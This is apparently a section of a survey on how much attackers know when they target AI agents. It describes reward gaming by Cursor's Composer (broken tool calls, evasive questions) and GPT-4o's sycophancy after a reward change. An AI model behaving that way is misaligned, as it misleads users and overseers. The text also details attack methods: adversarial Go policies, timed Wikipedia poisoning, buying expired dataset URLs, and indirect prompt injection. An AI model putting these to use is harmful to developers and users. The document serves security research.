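Apruzzese and colleagues recommend adding costs to threat models. A designer would first estimate how likely an attack is by comparing the attacker's potential gain with the attack's cost, then combine that likelihood with the potential damage to get the risk, and finally decide whether a defence is worth its own cost. The cost of an attack includes getting the knowledge it requires. If an attack needs the victim's parameters, the attacker must bear the cost of stealing them, while an attack that needs only a good guess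 at the architecture may cost almost nothing to prepare.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, use a simple formula to argue that most companies don't need robust models, meaning models that developers have trained to resist adversarial inputs. Robust models tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If every attack on the normal model succeeds and every mistake costs the same, the two models break even when:

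z = A × p

If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. That threshold does not account for training the robust model, which Raff and colleagues say can require 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all mistakes cost the same. If an error caused by an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the same reasoning gives:

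z = kAp / (1 − p + kp)

The robust model could lose 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still break even with k at 10, and almost 48 points with k at 100. Raff and colleagues recognise that attacks can cost far more than ordinary errors, and give the example of a loan applicant who moves the money to a country that won't help recover it.

The formula can also include the attacker's knowledge. If only a fraction s of attacks succeed and all mistakes cost the same, the break-even point becomes z = Aps. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. At 33%, the robust model in the example could give up only about 0.3 points instead of 0.95. A company that assumes white-box attackers when its real attackers know much less would give up too much for robustness.

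The formula treats each prediction separately, which makes it harder to apply to an agent. One wrong move at a critical moment can end a game or crash a robot, so an attacker might do great damage while altering a tiny share of the observations.

Raff and colleagues also rate nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge. They consider all white-box attacks impractical for a typical company, grey-box and black-box evasion realistic, and grey-box and black-box poisoning unrealistic. These ratings are their own judgement, and the poisoning rating is the most doubtful for agents. They propose adding a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label so that any later change can be detected. This would not help against a malicious simulator, because its data would already be misleading when signed.

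They also suggest using the update schedule as a defence. If a company retrains its model every quarter, an attack designed for the old version may stop working. How well this works depends on how often attacks transfer from the old version to the new one. In the 2017 Pong transfer test, most of the altered observations also affected the second network, so retraining an agent on much the same experience might not protect it for long.

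### The case for assuming full knowledge

One argument for assuming that attackers know everything is that secrets get out. Raff and colleagues describe a facial-recognition service that exposed its code and training data through a badly configured web service. In another case they describe, people worked out an antivirus product's secret list for avoiding false alarms and used it to make malicious files look safe. Kerckhoffs's principle guards against the same danger, but a company whose agent is stolen can't recover by changing a key. It may have to train another agent, which could share many of the same weaknesses.

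Keeping a design secret may also provide little protection, even if attackers never learn it. In a 2020 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, entrants could query several malware detectors but not inspect them. The winner got every sample past every detector using simple, known techniques.

Apruzzese and colleagues print an exchange in which a reviewer of their paper considered it reasonable to design a defence for attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on a defence that works only because attackers don't know what it is. A designer can test whether a defence depends on secrecy by telling the attacker about the defence and letting the attacker adapt. *Security of Deep Research Agents* found almost no tests of this kind among the 14 studies that evaluated defences.

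Defenders of worst-case testing also argue that weaker tests miss real weaknesses. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, provide evidence from nine transfer attacks and 181 image classifiers. Researchers had usually tested defended models with attacks built on undefended surrogates. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the best of these attacks lowered the accuracy of defended models by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The best attack built on a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.2 points.

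The result shows that testers should assume a competent attacker who chooses a suitable surrogate, but it doesn't show that they must assume full knowledge, because these attackers still had no access to the victim.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defend white-box tests as a way to audit a system and find vulnerabilities that weaker tests may miss. They attacked teams of agents trained to earn reward without breaking safety rules. Their attacker had access to the agents' policies and to their critics, the networks that estimate future reward or safety cost. In one simulated task, it altered the observations of three of the six agents.

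| Victims' training algorithm | Safety cost, no attack | Random noise | White-box attack aimed at safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 46.8 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 |

A tester who tried only random noise would have concluded that the MAPPO-Lag agents were safe. For the last two algorithms, noise caused about as much harm as the white-box attack, but it also lowered the agents' reward and would have been easier to notice. Zhu and colleagues did not test an attacker with a surrogate, so the results don't show how much of the harm an outsider could cause. They list the need for white-box access as a limitation.

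### The case against

Critics of worst-case assumptions reply that an attacker with full access usually has easier options. Raff and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to change a patient's cancer diagnosis. The attacker could alter the medical scan to fool a model, but anyone able to do that undetected could more easily change the patient's record. Companies also have limited budgets. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why his team should prioritise adversarial examples when many other, more common attacks already get past detectors.

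In his 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini urged researchers to attack real systems under realistic threat models. He pointed out that someone attacking a content filter or malware detector may not know its architecture or how it processes inputs, and may be able to make only a few queries. White-box experiments remove these difficulties.

Few attacks had been recorded to justify the worst case, either. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". But victims may not notice or report such attacks. *Position* (2025) calls adversarial examples "a clear and present danger" and expects the risk to grow as more systems give people a reason to manipulate them. Raff and colleagues partly agree. They write that if a company fixes its ordinary security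 problems, an adversarial attack will eventually become the easiest way in. They recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models many others build on.

Attacks could also come to require less effort. Much of that effort is expert time, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) benchmarks AI models on breaking published defences without human help. As models get better at this, attackers will need less expertise.

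Fenaux and colleagues measured how much a defender gains from hiding whether its model is defended. They compared a game in which attacker and defender choose at the same time with one in which the attacker sees the defender's choice first. Revealing the choice lowered the defender's accuracy in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but only by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

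Hiding the fact that a model is defended gains little, because a sensible attacker will usually assume that it is. The same may be true of hiding an agent's architecture if most developers start from the same few public models, but not of hiding its parameters, which nobody could guess.

### Research problems, audits and estimates of risk

Some of the disagreement comes from treating a research problem as a real-world threat. A white-box attack on an Atari agent can reveal what the agent's network has learned, even if nobody would mount the attack. Raff and colleagues support such research for this reason, though they don't expect it to improve deployed systems directly. Apruzzese and colleagues also accept perfect-knowledge attackers in research. The confusion arises when researchers justify an experiment by citing a threat it didn't test. Behzadan and Munir, for example, suggested that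 their attack could make drones collide, but their evidence came from the game Pong.

An auditor wants to know how much harm an attack could do within stated limits, not how likely the attack is. Giving the tester full knowledge makes sense here, because a system that withstands a strong attacker will probably withstand weaker ones. Developers can also do this easily, since they already have the agent's parameters, reward function and update schedule.

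Estimating risk also requires evidence about attackers. If a white-box attack makes a robot crash in 80% of trials, the robot has a serious weakness, but its owner can't conclude that an attack is likely without knowing who could obtain the parameters, who could alter the robot's observations and what they would gain. The survey's 4.1% is only the share of projects that met the conditions for white-box evasion, and most of those may never attract an attacker.

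Outside auditors often know less about a model than a worst-case test assumes. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they often get only black-box access to leading AI models, at the developer's discretion. Developers also sometimes update a model during an evaluation, which can invalidate the earlier results. An auditor who doesn't know the update schedule may therefore finish testing a model that the developer has already replaced.

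## Deployed systems: what attackers could learn and what they used

Surveys show what practitioners believe outsiders can access. A few deployed systems provide more direct evidence, because researchers attacked them openly or their operators explained how they train and update them.

### Finding a weakness in KataGo

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search looks ahead from the current position. The program plays better with more search, measured in visits per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to beat it.

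Nearly everything an attacker might want to know about KataGo was public. Its developer publishes the code and the networks from the whole training run, and the reward comes from winning under a stated set of rules. The researchers still gave their attacker only grey-box access, which meant it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not use the parameters or calculate gradients. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this access, even if the program is commercial. The researchers also assumed that the victim would not change during the attack.

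The attacker trained an adversary by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. As the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A beginner that loses almost every game to a superhuman opponent learns slowly, so the attacker used KataGo's public training history to start the adversary against early versions and move it on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary exploited a detail of the reward. KataGo trained under scoring rules for computers, which count doomed stones that human players would normally agree to remove. The adversary tricked KataGo into passing while such stones stood in KataGo's territory, then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too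 early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The second adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% at ten million visits, when a single move can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Amateurs could beat this adversary, so it had learned little about Go beyond KataGo's weakness.

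### Exploiting the weakness without the network

Using the weakness required far less knowledge than finding it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played the same strategy without computer help. On a public Go server, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else ran. The expert could not query the bot's network and had no large collection of its games. Other people later used the strategy to beat other leading programs, including Tencent's closed-source FineArt.

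The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not practised on. Wang and colleagues report that it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, so the predictions were often wrong. A person who understood the strategy could adapt it to each opponent. Keeping a Go program's network secret therefore gave little protection once somebody had found the weakness in a similar public program.

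Finding the attack was the hard part. People had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but the researchers knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited either weakness.

### What retraining changed

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary gradually stopped working, but it regained much of its success after further training against the new networks.

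In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) used the same grey-box threat model to attack later versions of KataGo and to test two defences of their own. For the first defence, they trained a victim and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network.

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
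|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring adversary | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original ring adversary | 32 | 0 of 50 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New adversary with a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
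| Victim after nine rounds | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Victim after nine rounds | New adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original ring adversary | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

More search generally makes a victim harder to beat, so rows with different numbers of visits are not directly comparable. Even so, retraining the victim clearly defeated the old attack, and retraining the attack made it work again. In the nine-round experiment, each new victim quickly learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, while adversaries kept beating older victims.

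An attacker's success therefore depended heavily on which version it faced and whether it could practise on that version. Knowing about an update in advance would have helped less, because the attacker could not start practising until it had the new network. An owner who updated often enough might stay ahead. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the victims. Tseng and colleagues suggest exploring defences that update the victim while attackers are still learning to beat it, which would remove the assumption of a fixed victim.

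One adversary trained only against the last victim, without access to the eight intermediate ones. It did well at 512 visits but won only 4% of games at 4,096, while the adversary trained against every version won 42% even at 65,536. Training against every version may have helped, but that adversary also used more than five times as much compute.

The attacks on the vision transformer test how much knowing the architecture helps an attacker. The original adversary occasionally beat the transformer without having trained against it, and after retraining it won most of the time with another version of the ring attack. An attacker who guessed the wrong architecture would therefore still have known what kind of mistake to look for. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, and suspect that self-play training is.

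### Predictable snapshots of Wikipedia

KataGo's attacker could wait for each new version, but an attacker who wants to poison training data may have to act before a certain time, so the update schedule matters more. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied this problem for datasets that developers collect from the web, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. The attacker needed the same kind of knowledge about timing, although the models trained on these datasets were not reinforcement learning agents.

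Many language models learn from Wikipedia. Anyone can edit an article, but other editors often remove malicious changes within minutes. Developers usually download a periodic snapshot instead of the live site, so a malicious edit stays in the training data if the snapshot captures it before an editor removes it.

Wikimedia took snapshots of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Copying every article took nearly a day, so the dates alone didn't show when a given article would be copied. But Wikimedia published the progress of each snapshot, and each one copied the articles in the same order at a similar pace. The researchers inferred past copying times from the public record of edits and used them to predict future ones, usually to within about 30 minutes.

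The 2017 attacker would also have needed to know when the victim's refresh cycle started. Wikimedia published the equivalent fact.

By a cautious estimate, an attacker could have placed a malicious edit in 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, partly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots. Carlini and colleagues calculated these figures from records of how long past malicious edits had survived, without editing any articles themselves. They acknowledge that account bans and limits on editing would make the real figures lower.

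They proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of them from randomly timed edits. An attacker could know everything about the procedure except the order and still not know when a particular article would be copied. They also suggested holding each snapshot for a day so that trusted editors could correct it before release.

A second attack in the same study targeted image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the images separately. When an address expires, anyone can buy it and change what later downloads contain. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. The attacker doesn't need to know when the next download will happen, because they control the content at the address for as long as they own it.

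Neither attack required inside information. Carlini and colleagues checked two datasets for signs that someone had already bought addresses to poison them, and found none.

### Rewards and release schedules that companies publish

Some companies disclose facts that the 2017 attacker would have had to assume or estimate. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains this feature on users' choices. In their example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

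0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. Rewards of 3 and −1 would produce the same behaviour, so an observer who watched only the suggestions could at best infer the 25% threshold. The published example also gives the scale of the rewards, which inverse reinforcement learning could not recover. But the example is simplified, because the real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can go on to make others, and Cursor does not give those numbers.

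The post also describes the update schedule. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step, whereas it says most other companies released a new model every few months. Any user can affect the reward by accepting or rejecting suggestions, but Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so one person's choices would have made up a tiny part of each update.

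Cursor used a similar method for Composer, its agentic coding model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. Each version first had to pass a set of tests, so an outsider who read this would know the shortest time between releases but not when the next one would appear.

They also describe two faults in the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both faults, so the details would be of limited use to an attacker, but they still show how the company turned behaviour into rewards and where that process had gone wrong.

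OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) disclosed part of the reward used to train GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after an update made the model too eager to please its users. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the behaviour in check. Nobody had attacked the model, but the incident suggests that ordinary feedback can help change a released model in ways its developer doesn't intend.

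The post gives a detailed timetable, but it was published after the events. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, finished the next day and started to withdraw it on April 28. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and had not announced this one in advance. The night before the withdrawal, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. An attacker who tracked only model releases would have missed that change.

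The three posts show that an attacker can sometimes read about a reward instead of inferring it, though the exact formula usually stays private. None of them reports an attempt by outsiders to manipulate the feedback.

### From published documents to probing

Reading what a company publishes is a recognised step in an attack. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of methods that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE's *Reconnaissance* entry covers both active and passive ways of gathering information about a target. Several of the methods in the catalogue supply the facts that appear in threat models, and they require different amounts of access:

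- An attacker can read research papers, including those by the target's employees. MITRE's *Search Open Technical Databases* notes that companies often train a public architecture further on private data, so knowing the architecture helps an attacker build a more realistic surrogate.
- The target's own website may contain technical details of its AI products, as MITRE points out in another entry. Cursor's posts are an example.
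- MITRE's *Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis* covers looking for known weaknesses in the same class of model, and for existing code that exploits them. People who used the ring attack on other Go programs did something similar.
- An attacker can identify the model's family from documentation or by sending it carefully chosen inputs, according to MITRE's *Discover AI Model Family*. The fingerprinting methods described earlier fit here.
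- MITRE's *Discover AI Artifacts* concerns private sources, such as the software and data systems a company uses for training. An attacker usually has to get into the company's systems first.

These descriptions focus on the model and the technology around it. The same searches could also reveal rewards and release schedules, which matter more for an agent that keeps learning.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

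Many deployed agents are now language models that read web pages, emails and files, and can act on what they find. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in that material for the agent to follow. This is an observation attack, and it works because language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies these attacks as black-box and notes that the attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it. That is much easier than altering a robot's camera feed.

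Experiments assume different amounts of knowledge. The attacker in *IterInject* (2026) controls one source that the agent reads and may watch its visible actions, but cannot see the user's request, the system prompt or the model's parameters. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) assumes that the attacker has white-box access or knows how the system retrieves information, and acknowledges that neither is typical of real search products.

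A developer's own testers come closer to those white-box conditions. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes formal safety tests and staff who spend significant time with each model before its release, while most outsiders get access only afterwards. Early access did not guarantee a good decision about the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because other tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well.

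### What a correct name was worth

In *AgentDojo* (2024), Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues measured how much two specific facts help an attacker. AgentDojo simulates offices, banks, travel services and workplace chats in which agents carry out tasks for a user while reading text that an attacker may have altered. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task, which a program checks by examining what changed in the simulation. Researchers still use AgentDojo, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 combinations of user and attacker tasks, up from 629.

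The researchers tested GPT-4o with injections that addressed the model or the user by name:

| What the injection named | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 45.8% |
| The right user | 46.1% |
| The right model | 44.8% |
| The right user and model | 47.7% |
| The wrong user | 23.2% |
| The wrong model | 23.7% |

Knowing both names raised the success rate by only 1.9 percentage points. With 629 tests, the margin of error is about four points, so that gain may be due to chance. But a wrong name cut the success rate roughly in half.

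If an attacker knows the user's name, and naming the wrong model always lowers success to 23.7%, then using both names is better than using neither only when the attacker is more than 92% sure of the model. Passive fingerprinting by a website, as described earlier, was not that accurate. In this test, an attacker with an uncertain guess would usually have done better to leave out the model's name.

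The attacker's capability and the agent's permissions had much larger effects than knowledge of the names. The wording of the injection made a large difference, and choosing the best of four wordings for each task raised success by another 10 points. Attacks succeeded 92% of the time in the workplace chat, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of the text that the agent read there. A defence that let the agent use only the tools its task required reduced success to 7.5%.

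GPT-4o is an old model, so the success rates themselves are weak evidence about current agents. The test also covers only one use of the model's identity, which is addressing the model by name. An attacker who knows the model could also practise on it and refine the injection, which might help far more. Debenedetti and colleagues note that most injections at the time were generic and did not use knowledge of the model.

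### Injections found on the web

In 2026, several groups searched public websites for existing prompt injections. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) covered 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages. In Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplied most of the data, only about one page in 120,000 contained an injection.

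The instructions showed little knowledge of particular victims. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and 99% were meant to make the model abandon its task. About 70% were in code that browsers do not display, so the people who wrote them knew that AI systems read parts of a page that people don't see. Some were meant for a general type of system, such as one that screens job applicants. Many came from people who would not usually count as attackers, including site owners who wanted to protect their content or detect AI visitors.

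The researchers tried the instructions on 13 models. Smaller models reading plain text followed them up to 8% of the time, but the rate fell to 0.2% to 1.1% when the models received more of the page's structure. The 2026 survey of agent security cites success rates of 50% to 80% for research attacks on coding agents. Tailoring an attack to its victim may explain part of this gap, but the two sets of tests also used different agents and tasks.

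Google searched monthly archives of two to three billion pages and also found mostly simple attempts, such as pranks and business promotion. A few tried to steal data or delete files. Google did not find significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025, even though anyone could have copied them. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more sophisticated. The security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of real injections the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

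*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the clearest evidence of an attacker choosing a target. It describes a page that sold military-style glasses through a fake discount and contained hidden text intended to make an AI system approve the advertisement. The attacker knew or guessed that an AI system might review the page, and knew which verdict to aim for, but nothing in the report suggests that they knew which model would read it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real advertisement checker.

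### Attacks that the searches would miss

Searches like these are more likely to find crude injections than careful ones. Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 known phrases and variations, and Google also began with known patterns. An attacker who wrote an original injection for one company's agent might use none of those phrases, and could send it by email or put it in a private document, where no public archive would record it. Google's search left out most social media for a similar reason.

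*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) extends this kind of search to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It has to separate attacks from hidden text that projects use to coordinate their own agents.

Even when researchers find an injection, they rarely know whether a deployed agent followed it. Khodayari and colleagues had to measure success in their own experiments. Unit 42 rated the severity of attacks by the attackers' intent, because defenders have little information about which attacks succeed. The few confirmed cases therefore can't show how often attacks work or how much the successful attackers knew.
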